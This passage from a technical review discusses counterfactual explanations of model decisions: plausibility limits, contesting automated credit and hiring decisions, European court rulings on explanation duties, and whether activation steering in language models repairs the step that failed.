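minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to h(x′) = y′ and p(x′, y′) ≥ δ

Here p(x′, y′) is an estimate of how common cases like x′ are in the desired class, and δ is the lowest density that counts as plausible. To estimate p, they describe the class as a few bell-shaped clusters, each with a centre μⱼ and a covariance matrix Σⱼ that gives its shape. The requirement then becomes:

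(x′ − μⱼ)ᵀ Σⱼ⁻¹ (x′ − μⱼ) ≤ rⱼ for at least one cluster j

This means x′ must lie inside an ellipse around some cluster's centre. A higher δ gives a smaller rⱼ and so a smaller ellipse. The search runs once for each cluster and keeps the result closest to the original.

Actionability is simpler to enforce, since the search can hold some features fixed or let others, such as age, change in only one direction. Karimi and colleagues sort features into those a person can change directly (a bank balance), those that change only as a result of something else (a credit score) and those that never change (a birthplace).

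An edit can be realistic even if it alters a feature the person can't change. In one example, a Middle Eastern student is refused a US visa to attend a conference. Similar students from other countries get visas, so the same profile with a different birthplace is realistic, but the student can't change where they were born.

### When an unrestricted edit misleads

A rejected applicant cannot act on an edit that describes an impossible person. Such an edit can also mislead an engineer, because models are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, and adversarial examples are often inputs of this kind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the model's answers on such inputs extrapolation. An edit that relies on one of these answers may show only how the model behaves on inputs it was never meant to handle.

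*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which limiting edits to plausible ones rules out a false cause. A model at Facebook predicted whether a code change would slow a program down. In the example, a programmer has replaced an optimised function call with a slower, general one, and the model predicts a slowdown. Making the program return "await 5", which is nonsense in that context, reverses the prediction. An engineer who took this edit as the explanation would investigate the return line instead of the slow call.

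Their own method hides a few pieces of the code and has a language model fill the gaps with code a programmer could plausibly have written. The resulting edit replaces the slow call with a different function and so points to the likely cause.

However, some adversarial examples are realistic, as *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) also warns. Bender and colleagues therefore also require that pictures close to the edited one get the new label, and that the edit point in the direction in which the classifier is locally most sensitive. As a partial check, they count how many edits also change the label given by a retrained copy of the classifier.

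That check helps find faults that come from the training data, since a retrained copy would probably share them. But if an error comes from a quirk of one set of weights, an edit that exposes the quirk would fail the check, even though it would be the right explanation for the model in use.

### What a restricted search cannot report

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) give an example of the opposite case, in which realism hides a fault, in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a simple network to read handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. They then took a 9 that the network read correctly and searched for edits that would make it answer 7. The basic search returned a picture almost identical to the original 9. REVISE, a method that searches within a separate generative model of the data, returned a much more convincing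 7. The network was highly confident that both pictures showed a 7.

Only the first picture shows that the network is fragile. If a faint smudge later made the network misclassify a 9, this fragility would be a large part of the reason. An engineer who saw only realistic edits would conclude that the network outputs 7 only when the image has the shape of a 7.

The same problem arises whenever a model fails on unusual inputs, such as the bearded women that an image generator could hardly ever draw.

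Limiting edits to features a person can change is harder to justify in diagnosis, because a model can use a feature whether or not the person can change it. For example, if the search had held age fixed, it would not have shown an auditor that the credit classifier would have accepted the 32-year-old German man at 38. *Explanation Hacking* (2024) argues more broadly that explanations of automated decisions should aim at understanding, and that the preference for feasible advice has ethical downsides.

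Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that an applicant may get helpful advice without learning which other features counted heavily against her. US credit rules, by contrast, require a lender to disclose all the actual principal reasons for a refusal.

Cito and colleagues considered limiting their edits to the lines a programmer had just added, which are the easiest to act on. They decided against it after talking to engineers, because the model also used the deleted lines and the surrounding code. In their later study, three users at first dismissed edits to code they could not act on, but on reflection found them useful.

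Those users also judged whether each of 30 predictions was right, and were correct 26 times. An unreasonable explanation was their strongest reason to distrust a prediction. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped. It does suggest that a strange edit can be a sign that the prediction is wrong, and that a filter strict enough to remove every strange edit would remove that sign.

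### Whose model a realistic edit explains

Density estimates, generative models and language models all add a second model to the search. The second model determines which edits count as realistic, so the explanation depends on it as well as on the model that made the error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that someone then has to check the second model too.

Artelt and Hammer prove that if a classifier is perfect, the nearest plausible counterfactual is the nearest sufficiently common case of the desired class. The requirement that the classifier predict that class, h(x′) = y′, makes no difference, so every perfect classifier gets the same explanation. A second theorem extends this to imperfect classifiers that classify both the original case and that nearest common case correctly. Artelt and Hammer present these results as a way to simplify the calculation, but for diagnosis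 the results are a warning, because the explanation contains nothing that distinguishes one such classifier from another.

The theorems cover cases that the classifier gets right, but part of the reasoning also applies to errors. Suppose that nearly all dog photographs have a shape reading of at least 0.8, with any amount of snow. The greyed photograph of a dog has a snow reading of 0 and a shape reading of 0.4, so the nearest plausible dog photograph has a shape reading of 0.8 and still no snow. The model's score for it is 2 × 0.8 − 1.5 = +0.1, which gives the correct output. Limiting edits to plausible photographs therefore changes the explanation from "add snow", which is misleading, to "restore the shape", which is right.

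If the snow's weight is set to zero, the resulting model still gets the greyed photograph wrong, and the restricted search returns the same edit. The explanation is right about the photograph in both cases, but an engineer could not learn from it that the first model depends on snow and the second does not use it. An unrestricted search would distinguish the two models, because adding snow corrects only the first model's output.

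This happens because the greyed photograph is unusual, so the density requirement alone pushes the search to a typical dog, which both models recognise. If a misclassified photograph is already typical, it meets the density requirement from the start, and only the classifier's wrong answer forces the search to move. A plausibility limit is therefore most likely to hide a model's behaviour when the misclassified input is unusual.

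The same dispute exists over feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. One method of calculating the attributions, which keeps to realistic combinations of features, gave some credit to body mass index. The model never received body mass index, but the method credited it because it is correlated with features the model did receive. The other method breaks the correlations, so it tests the model on combinations that may never occur, but it gave body mass index no credit.

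*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) argues that realism alone can't make something an explanation. An algorithm could pick a random direction among those that keep an image realistic, and that direction would have nothing to do with the model.

Altmeyer and colleagues try to use the model itself to make counterfactuals realistic. They call a counterfactual plausible if it fits the real distribution of the desired class, and faithful if it fits what the model has learned about that class. To sample what the model has learned, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them, with some added noise, to raise the model's score for the class. Their method, ECCCo, looks for a nearby edit with a high class score and little uncertainty about the label, without using a separate model of the data.

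The table shows their results on California housing records. Lower numbers mean the edits were closer to the samples or to the real cases.

| Model | Method | Distance from the model's own samples | Distance from real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Basic search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Networks also trained to generate realistic inputs | Basic search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
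| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, the most faithful edits were more than three times as far from real cases as REVISE's. For the networks that had also learned to generate realistic inputs, the two methods gave nearly the same results. Realistic edits may therefore describe a model accurately if it has learned what real cases look like, but make it seem better than it is if it hasn't.

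The comparison favours ECCCo somewhat, because the method and the samples both rely on the model's class scores. It is also debatable how much an ordinary classifier "has learned" about what inputs look like, since its training only rewards it for separating the classes.

### Training a model to have better counterfactuals

If realistic edits describe only some models faithfully, one response is to change the model. *Counterfactual Training*, a paper from January 2026 by Altmeyer and three colleagues, adds three steps to ordinary training:

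1. Search for counterfactuals for a sample of the training cases, holding any protected features fixed.
2. Pair each counterfactual with a real case from the desired class, and adjust the model to raise the real case's score for that class and lower the counterfactual's. The two adjustments balance out as the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases.
3. Take an early stage of each search, when the input has barely changed, and train the model to keep its original label. This is a form of adversarial training.

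In the second step, the method copies the counterfactual's value for a protected feature, such as age, into the real case before comparing the two, so a difference in age never counts. The model then has to rely more on other features. The researchers prove that this lowers a linear classifier's relative sensitivity to age, under assumptions that include features being uncorrelated within each class.

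The researchers compared the method with ordinary training on nine datasets, measuring the total change needed to flip a prediction without altering the protected features. These are the results for the five real datasets, where the protected feature was age or, for the handwritten digits, the top and bottom rows of pixels.

| Data | Distance from real cases | Cost of the edit | Sensitivity to protected features |
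|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | No clear change | No clear change | 0.74 → 0.48 |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| Credit card defaults | −10% | +18% | 0.20 → 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit (loans) | −11% | −66% | 0.16 → 0.71 |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 0.35 → 0.17 |

Counterfactual training does change how models behave under adversarial attack. The accuracy of some ordinary models fell almost to zero, while the models from counterfactual training held up much better. This matters for the fragile digit reader, because tiny changes could flip its answer.

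There is much less evidence that the method removes everyday errors. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same on most datasets and fell substantially on the Give Me Some Credit loans. The researchers think the ordinary model's accuracy there depended on meaningless associations. Even where accuracy stays the same, the new model could make different errors from the ordinary one, which the overall figures would not show.

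The loan results also show how an explanation can improve while the model behavior it is supposed to reflect gets worse. With age held fixed, the cost of an edit fell by 66%, the largest fall on any of the nine datasets, but the measured sensitivity to age more than quadrupled. An applicant would see a shorter route to approval with no mention of age, even though the model may depend on age more than before. The researchers caution that their sensitivity measure may not suit this dataset.

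They also acknowledge that a feature people can change may stand in for one they can't. Explanations could then never mention age even though the model still uses much of the same information. Realistic explanations don't prevent deliberate concealment either. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), researchers trained models so that counterfactual searches would not reveal their biases, and some of the resulting edits looked more realistic than those from an unmodified model.

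Some cases may have no explanation. On the census data, the share of searches that reached the desired label fell from 99% to 68%, though the researchers say longer searches would find more. Because the method produces a new model, its counterfactuals cannot explain why the old one erred. To check whether retraining fixed an error, an engineer has to run the new model on the original case and similar ones.

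### Choosing limits for the purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that whether attributions should follow the model or the data depends on what someone wants to explain. In their loan experiment, attributions that followed the model were better at identifying changes that would lower an applicant's predicted risk. In a simulated search for the genes behind a drug response, where the goal was to understand the biology rather than one particular model, attributions that followed the data recovered more of the true causes.

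Advice to an applicant should be limited to realistic edits to features the applicant can change, and it needs evidence that the action would improve the outcome being predicted. A security test needs neither limit, since an attacker can submit any input the system accepts. When diagnosing a model's error, holding constant the features that people can't change only hides evidence. Cito and colleagues' solution of searching all edits and filtering the results afterwards if someone needs advice is better.

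Whether to require plausible edits is less clear-cut, and an engineer can learn more by running the search with and without that requirement. For the greyed dog, the unrestricted search reveals the weight the model gives to snow, while the restricted search points to the dog's lost shape. For the digit 9, the gap between an almost invisible edit and a complete redrawing indicates that the network is fragile. When the failed input is unusual, real examples of the same kind are more useful than either search, because they test the model on the kind of input where it failed without relying on a second model to determine what such inputs look like.

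## Many counterfactuals are true at once, and who picks the one shown

An engineer with access to a model can run the search for counterfactuals with and without limits and compare the answers, but a rejected applicant usually cannot. The lender or employer runs the search and sends the applicant one result, although many other changes would also have reversed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) ask which kinds of faulty decision a person could expose with such an explanation. They conclude that the right counterfactual can be good evidence, but that no procedure reliably picks it.

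### Justification, recourse and contestability

Huang and Grote separate three purposes an explanation might serve. Justification concerns whether an institution should use the model at all. Experts judge this from the model's overall record, and developers have to show that the model is reliable. Recourse leaves the decision in place and helps the person get a better one next time. Contestability gives the person information they can use as grounds for demanding that the institution revoke a past decision.

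Advice on recourse assumes that the two sides are cooperating. A person who contests a decision suspects a mistake and has to find it, but the institution may prefer that nobody does, because it could lose trust or face legal claims.

Huang and Grote ask only that the evidence show a serious possibility of error. That is enough to start a review, but overturning the decision would take stronger evidence. They also assume that the decision was fully automated, since otherwise the person would need to know how a human official interpreted the model's output.

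### Discrimination

In their first type of failure, a decision depends on something the institution should not have used. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs with employers whose screening software used personality tests. A lawsuit alleged that the screening excluded people because of their mental health.

The counterfactual that mattered to Behm was that a better test result would have got him an interview, since otherwise he could hardly blame the test. Even if it were true, he would still have to show that his disorder had lowered the result and that the disorder had little bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point. Another applicant with the same result might have no such reports, so the same explanation could be useful to Behm but not to that applicant.

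The counterfactual "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" needs much less support, and may be enough by itself. But it is a claim about one decision, so it does not establish that the model disadvantages a whole group. A model with similar results across groups can still have rejected one person because of race.

A counterfactual about race would not reveal discrimination through a proxy, such as a postcode in a segregated city. If the model receives an applicant's postcode but not their race, changing race alone cannot change its output.

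### A pattern that does not fit the person

A model can also use a legitimate feature, be accurate overall and still be wrong about someone. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation is that he would not have been classed as high-risk if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and iron deficiency can cause anaemia. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the model is right about 95% of people, he can argue that he is probably among the 5% it gets wrong.

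He can learn from the counterfactual which pattern to challenge, but not that the pattern fails in his case. To recognize that, he needs to know about iron, anaemia and his own condition.

The example is also weaker than Huang and Grote suggest. Yaojun can show that the pattern behind the prediction does not apply, but the prediction may still be correct, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness. He has grounds for a review, which is all Huang and Grote's standard requires, but the review could end with the same prediction.

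### Errors in the data or the formula

The last failure type covers clerical errors, outdated records and wrong calculations. Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank's system refuses her on the grounds that her debts are too high for her income. Much depends on the explanation she receives. Suppose the limit is 40% of income, and she earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,200 towards debts (30%), but the bank has recorded her payments as $2,000 (50%).

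The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the mortgage with a ratio of 40%. Her ratio is already lower, so she would see at once that something was wrong. The bank could also truthfully tell her that she would have got it with an income of $5,000, because $2,000 is 40% of that. She would probably take this as advice to earn more, and the error would stay in her file.

Even the more useful explanation doesn't show her whether the bank has mistyped a figure, kept an old one or used the wrong formula. Huang and Grote recommend the simpler safeguard of showing people their records and asking them to confirm the details. That would catch the wrong payments, but not a wrong formula unless the bank also showed her the ratio it had calculated.

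Huang and Grote do not claim that their list is complete, but in all of these cases the person needs one particular counterfactual, and nothing ensures that a search for the smallest change will return it.

### Counting the combinations

The features that help someone contest a decision also tend to differ from those that help with recourse. Race, sex and age help show discrimination because a decision should not depend on them, but a person can't act on advice to change them. The two sets of features can overlap, though. Yaojun could change his diet, and Aisha's debts matter for both purposes.

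Checking the suspect features one at a time isn't enough either. Huang and Grote give three statements that a rejected applicant might want to test:

- If you were white, you would have been offered an interview.
- If you were a man, you would have been offered an interview.
- If you were a white man, you would have been offered an interview.

The first two can be false and the third true, even with a simple model. Suppose an employer interviews everyone with at least 10 points, and its model gives 2 points for being white and 2 for being a man. The table shows what would happen to three applicants who are neither white nor men.

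| Applicant's points | If white | If a man | If a white man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10, interview | 10, interview | 12, interview |
| 7 | 9, rejected | 9, rejected | 11, interview |
| 5 | 7, rejected | 7, rejected | 9, rejected |

The applicant with 7 points comes from Huang and Grote's example. For k features that each have two values, there are 2ᵏ − 1 counterfactuals to check, one for each way of changing at least one feature. That is 3 for two features, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Features with more than two values give more counterfactuals.

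Huang and Grote say that all of these have to be checked to rule out discrimination. Even that can fail to detect it, as the applicant with 5 points shows. The model treats race and sex the same way for her as for the others, but all three statements are false for her because she was too far below the threshold. An auditor who checked only her case would miss the 4-point advantage that the model gives white men.

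### Choosing among true explanations

Now suppose a year of experience is worth 3 points. The employer can tell the applicant with 7 points that she would have got an interview with one more year. This explanation is true, changes only one feature and gives her something to do. But she would not learn from it that a white man with her record would have got the interview.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of selection explanation hacking, and argue in *Explanation Hacking* that the preference for feasible advice makes it easier. The employer doesn't have to lie, so checking whether the explanation is true would not expose the problem. Huang and Grote note that such advice also suggests it is up to the applicant to change, which is misleading if the fault lies in the decision.

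Selection can happen without bad intentions, because somebody has to choose how to measure distance. When Wachter and colleagues changed the measure in their law school example, the explanation changed too. There is also no single definition of a counterfactual: *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* distinguishes five types. An overseer who receives one explanation of a failure from the company that built the model is in much the same position as the applicant.

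An overseer also cannot assume that the explanations are a fair sample of the model's behaviour, because *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* showed that they can be deliberately manipulated.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose giving people the explanation that best helps them understand why the institution decided as it did. Huang and Grote object that this explanation could still leave out what a person needs. An applicant might be rejected mainly for lack of experience, but could still complain if being white would also have changed the result.

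Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. A minor influence can be a good reason to object to a decision without being the best account of why it happened. Someone diagnosing an error needs the best account, so Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's aim suits that task better. But an institution that chooses the "main" reason still has the freedom they worry about, unless somebody else can check the choice.

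Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that several different counterfactuals would often be more informative than the closest one. Giving several helps if they are varied enough, but the institution still chooses them and could send the applicant five that all involve gaining experience.

### Letting the affected person ask

As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting the affected person test a limited number of counterfactuals on the model. Behm could ask whether a better personality test result would have changed the decision, then whether being of a different race would have. He would not have to read that a doctorate would have got him the job, which may be true but gives him no grounds to contest the decision. This lets people, rather than the institution, choose the counterfactuals, using what they know about their own circumstances.

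Each extra question improves the person's chances, but methods that protect privacy and security have to limit the number of questions, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. When only a few questions are allowed, Huang and Grote suggest either testing the most plausible suspicions first or spreading the questions over different kinds of feature.

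Ten questions would cover few of the 1,023 combinations, but an applicant can often avoid the worst case. If the employer's model consistently favours white applicants and men, the applicant with 7 points can start by changing both features at once. The result is an interview, so she has her evidence after one question. If the result were still a rejection, neither change would have worked alone.

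This shortcut fails when the effects cancel out. Suppose the model instead gave 3 points for being white and took 3 away for being a man. She would reach 10 as a white woman but only 7 as a white man, and the combined question would hide the effect of race.

Returning the score as well as the decision would also help. The applicant with 5 points would then learn that being white would have raised her to 7, even though she would still have been rejected. If a model just adds up points, one such question per feature is enough to work out the score for every combination. But this also makes the model easy to copy, because anyone can work out all the weights of a linear score with k features from k + 1 well-chosen answers. In a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so testing each feature separately isn't enough to work out the score for every combination.

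People also have to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows everything about their own life but not which part matters. Behm might not have realised that his disorder mattered to the test. Huang and Grote suggest extending model cards, the short documents that describe a model's performance, to list the features that matter most on average. They also suggest providing case workers who have legal, statistical and specialist knowledge. A case worker who had seen earlier disputes might know where a model tends to fail.

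That support removes much of the appeal of counterfactual explanations, which were supposed to be cheap and easy for anyone to use. Huang and Grote accept this, and leave open how much cost is tolerable. They also acknowledge that people could use the answers to game the model, and that already privileged people would find this easiest. In earlier work criticising the right to explanation, Grote and Paulo favoured having independent institutions establish that models are safe, as with medicines. Such tests could find a 4-point advantage that no single applicant could detect, but they would not let the person with a wrong figure in her file correct it.

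Huang and Grote argue for their proposal in principle but have not tested it. It is unknown how often people would find a real error with, say, ten questions.

### Evidence strong enough to overturn a decision

Reversing a decision requires stronger grounds than starting a review. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask when an institution should reverse a decision by its own standards. They distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. The bank refuses an applicant whose recorded features give a true chance of 75%, but who would have repaid. The refusal was wrong about the applicant ("normatively incorrect") but correct given those features ("epistemically correct").

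A counterfactual, combined with the intuition that similar people should get the same decision, establishes only that there is an error among the decisions for similar people. Suppose a bank refuses one applicant and would accept another who earns $50 more. If the two should get the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but it might be the acceptance. The intuition can also be wrong. A lender may rightly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old, and any threshold will separate some people who are nearly alike.

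This doesn't contradict Huang and Grote, who need only enough evidence for a review. It also doesn't cover "if you had been white", because Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections such as discrimination, which can make a decision unlawful even when it is exactly what the features warrant.

They propose three other kinds of evidence. One is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about the person. This is different from having many counterfactuals for one model. Suppose a bank trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 accept. Whichever answer the features warrant, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

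The guaranteed chance of error is the smaller of the two shares, so it cannot exceed 50% and cannot by itself show that a decision is more likely to be wrong than right. It is a good reason to review the decision, but a weaker reason to reverse it than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. Agreement among the models would not prove the decision correct either, because they all learned from the same records.

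Incorrect feature values are much stronger evidence. If Aisha can prove that her payments are $1,200, and the model accepts her with that figure, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore have the institution tell people what data it used and let them test a limited number of alternative inputs. This is close to Huang and Grote's proposal, except that the person is correcting a specific error rather than exploring a suspicion.

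The remaining kind, overruling evidence, is information the model never received. Examples are Yaojun's thalassaemia and the hay fever of the uninfected visitor whose cough kept them out of the hospital. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more features cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions make the best possible use of the features in each case.

In real disputes, however, the institution usually has no model that includes the new evidence, so the applicant has to argue for its importance. Applicants will also tend to submit only evidence that helps them, whereas the proof assumes that the extra facts are known whether they help or hurt the applicant. A reviewer would therefore have to allow for selection by the applicant, just as the applicant has to allow for selection by the institution.

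### What European courts have required

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises a ruling on what they must be told. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to understand which personal data had been used and how. Saying how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate, but handing over an algorithm would not be enough.

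That in effect supports counterfactual explanations. The press release contains no rule for which variations a company should report, so the selection problem remains. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice went into more detail in October 2026, in four cases against the credit bureau SCHUFA. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), SCHUFA won its appeals, and a court in Dresden must rehear the cases. But the judges also said that when a score is decisive in a company's choice to accept or refuse someone, the bureau must explain to that person the rating it gave each category of data and the relative weight of those ratings. It can't withhold this by making a general appeal to business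 secrecy.

An account of the weighting gives the bureau less choice over what to show than a single counterfactual does. If the account is precise enough, a person can work out which changes would have mattered, including ones the bureau would not have chosen to mention. The precision required will depend partly on the new hearings in Dresden.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports more than this. In their reading, the right to an explanation could let a person test alternative inputs and learn whether equally good models disagree, and the right to express a point of view lets them submit new evidence. Neither ruling goes that far. The European court's remark about different data comes closest, but it lets the company choose the variations, while Freiesleben and colleagues would let the person choose.

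## Whether correcting a language model from the inside shows what went wrong

A refused applicant can, at best, test changes to what goes into a model. Engineers with access to the model can also change what happens inside it while it runs, as CCE does with image classifiers. With language models, the usual method is steering, or adding a direction to the model's internal activations to change its behaviour. In 2026, several groups tested whether steering that corrects a wrong answer acts on the step that had failed, and most of their results suggest that it does not.

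A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it passes a list of numbers, called activations, through its layers, and each layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, the model turns them into a score for each possible next token. Editing the activations at one layer can affect everything the model computes in later layers, but those layers also use information from other tokens that were not edited.

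### An edited value that the next step uses

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a task in which changing an intermediate step has a recognisable consequence. A model reads a sequence of moves and writes down the state after each one. Each state is made up of one of four positions and a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1. The position depends only on which moves have occurred, but the bit also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of the bit throughout. The researchers used two sets of rules for updating the bit, called Q8 and D8 after the mathematical groups they come from.

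They trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to write out these running states. Then they edited its activations at the token that records the current bit:

z̃ = z + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here z is the list of activations at that token, and μ(s) is the average list for state s. The state s̃ has the same position as s but the opposite bit. Π restricts the edit to 16 of the 3,584 dimensions. The edit doesn't change the written text, which might still show "1" while the activations resemble those for "0".

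If the model computes from the edited value, the next bit it writes should come from applying the next move to s̃ rather than s. The researchers scored only cases where the two results differ. The bit matched the result from s̃ in 80% of these cases under Q8 and 91% under D8. With random edits to the same number of dimensions, the match rate was about 2%.

An edit could also produce these figures by pushing the model towards a particular next bit, without changing the state it computes from. To test this, the researchers kept the edited state and swapped the next move for another that should give a different bit. The model's output matched the bit for the new move more often than the bit for the original, by 57 percentage points under Q8 and 68 under D8. In another control, they copied in activations from a different sequence, where the same state had led to the opposite next bit. The model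 still produced the correct bit for the current move in 80% of cases under Q8 and 90% under D8.

This is good evidence that the edit changed a value the model uses. The same experiment also shows that being able to read a value from the activations is only weak evidence that the model uses it. A simple classifier could read the current bit perfectly at that token in every version of the model, including one with no training on the task and one trained only on final answers. In those two versions, the edit did no better than chance.

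The conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers knew the rules exactly, had trained the model to write down every intermediate state, and supplied a correct record up to the edit. When the model wrote its own record, the figure for D8 stayed at 90%, but the figure for Q8 fell to 66%, below the 70% threshold they had set for success. The edits also replaced correct states with incorrect ones, whereas an engineer investigating an error would want to do the reverse.

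### Steering vectors far larger than natural changes

Shih and colleagues then examined function vectors, a common form of steering. To make one for translation, a researcher writes prompts with ten example translations, such as "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", followed by a new word. A shuffled version of each prompt pairs the same words wrongly ("dog → gato"). Attention heads move information between tokens, and the researcher finds the heads whose outputs do most to restore correct answers on the shuffled prompts. The function vector is the average output of these heads over 45 correct prompts. Adding it to the activations at the last token of a shuffled prompt should make the model translate correctly.

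On the Q8 task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. At most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the direct edit used, so the two methods may have changed different internal values despite their similar success rates. The researchers acknowledge, however, that later layers may have converted the rest of the vector into the same value.

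They next asked whether steering recreates the activations a model has when it does a task normally. They tested a Qwen model on changing present tense to past tense and a Llama model on translating English to Spanish, with 64 new prompts each. For comparison, they copied activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled one at the chosen layer and every later layer, which gave the right answer every time. The table shows how much each single-layer edit raised the right answer's advantage over an alternative, as a share of the increase from copying all those layers.

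| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Activations copied from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector shrunk to the size of the natural difference | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Other directions, as long as the function vector | 0.18 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.09 |

The natural difference is the distance between the activations for a correct prompt and for its shuffled version. The effective function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. When scaled down to that length, the vector had almost no effect. CCE limits each concept to the range found in real pictures, but these vectors had no comparable limit.

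The comparison directions matter just as much for diagnosis. In Llama, only the translation vector worked. In Qwen, a vector made for another task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector. An engineer who corrected Qwen's answers with the past-tense vector could not conclude that the model lacked a representation of the past tense, because the other vector would have corrected them too.

The researchers also changed which labels stood for which answers. The unedited models adapted to the new labels, but part of the steering effect remained tied to the old ones, so the vectors did more than push the models toward the correct answer.

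These results come from one task and one layer per model, which the researchers selected because steering worked well there. The single-layer copy may have failed because the information needed for the task is spread over several layers or tokens, since later layers can read the shuffled examples again. That would make it harder to locate the failed step, but it would not make the large vector a better guide to it.

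Steering with function vectors does not always work this well. *Steering off Course* (2025) reports that, with standard settings, function vectors matched the performance of prompting with five worked examples in only 20% of combinations of model and task. Searching over the settings raised this to 52%, but a successful edit is weaker evidence of what caused the error when more edits were tried to find it.

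### Leaving a wrong answer without reaching the right one

Unlike translation, which has an obvious right answer to steer towards, many decisions involve several options, and an edit can move a model from one wrong option to another. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) studies this in models that can call outside tools, such as a flight search. The model has to choose whether to call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly or say that it cannot help.

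They defined each type of error by the right option and the one the model chose, such as "should have asked, but called a tool". For each common type, they calculated a steering vector. A small classifier, the router, read the model's activations and steered the model only in cases that looked like one of these errors.

On one model, Phi-3.5-mini, this corrected a net 55 decisions. The router had steered 293 cases, with these results:

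| Before steering | Cases steered | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 107 | 93 (47 unchanged, 46 moved to another wrong option) |
| Right | 93 | 41 | 52 |

The net gain is 107 − 52 = 55. This figure leaves out the 46 decisions that went from one error to another, which don't change accuracy. A model that abandons a wrong answer must choose the right one if there are only two options, but with four it would be right only a third of the time if it picked at random among the other three. Of the 153 decisions that left the original error, 107 (70%) reached the right option, so the vectors did steer the model towards it, though far from reliably.

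Li and Li illustrate the problem with three requests about flights. In each one, steering makes the model ask the user for more information instead of calling the flight search. This corrects the model only in the first case, where the user has not given a departure city and the model had made one up. In the second, the available tools cannot answer the question, so the model should decline, and asking for a flight number is a different mistake. In the third, the user has already given every detail, so the original tool call was right and steering introduces an error.

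Collateral damage consists of cases that a model got right before an intervention and wrong after it. For Phi-3.5-mini, steering spoiled 52 decisions, which is 20% of all the decisions the model originally got right, but 56% of those that the router chose to steer. The second figure is the better guide to what the vectors do, because the first includes 171 decisions that the router did not steer. Even when the router had to meet a confidence threshold of 0.9, steering spoiled more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to.

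The damage doesn't prove that the vectors missed the step that failed. Suppose the model has an internal value for "a detail is missing". Setting it to "yes" would correct the model's responses to requests that lack a detail and spoil its responses to complete ones, even though the edit acted on the right value. But a vector that only made the model more likely to ask questions would produce the same pattern. The move-swap test could separate these possibilities in the state-tracking task because the researchers knew what the next step should do with each value, but nobody has such a rule for a model's choice of tools.

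A comparison on another model, Qwen3-8B, gives a further reason for caution. This model called a tool when it should have said it could not help. Li and Li tried to correct the error by steering, and also by just adjusting the scores of the four options at the output.

| Method | Left the original error | Reached the right option | Moved to another wrong option | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 52 | 38 | 14 | 38 |
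| Adjusting output scores | 58 | 37 | 21 | 35 |

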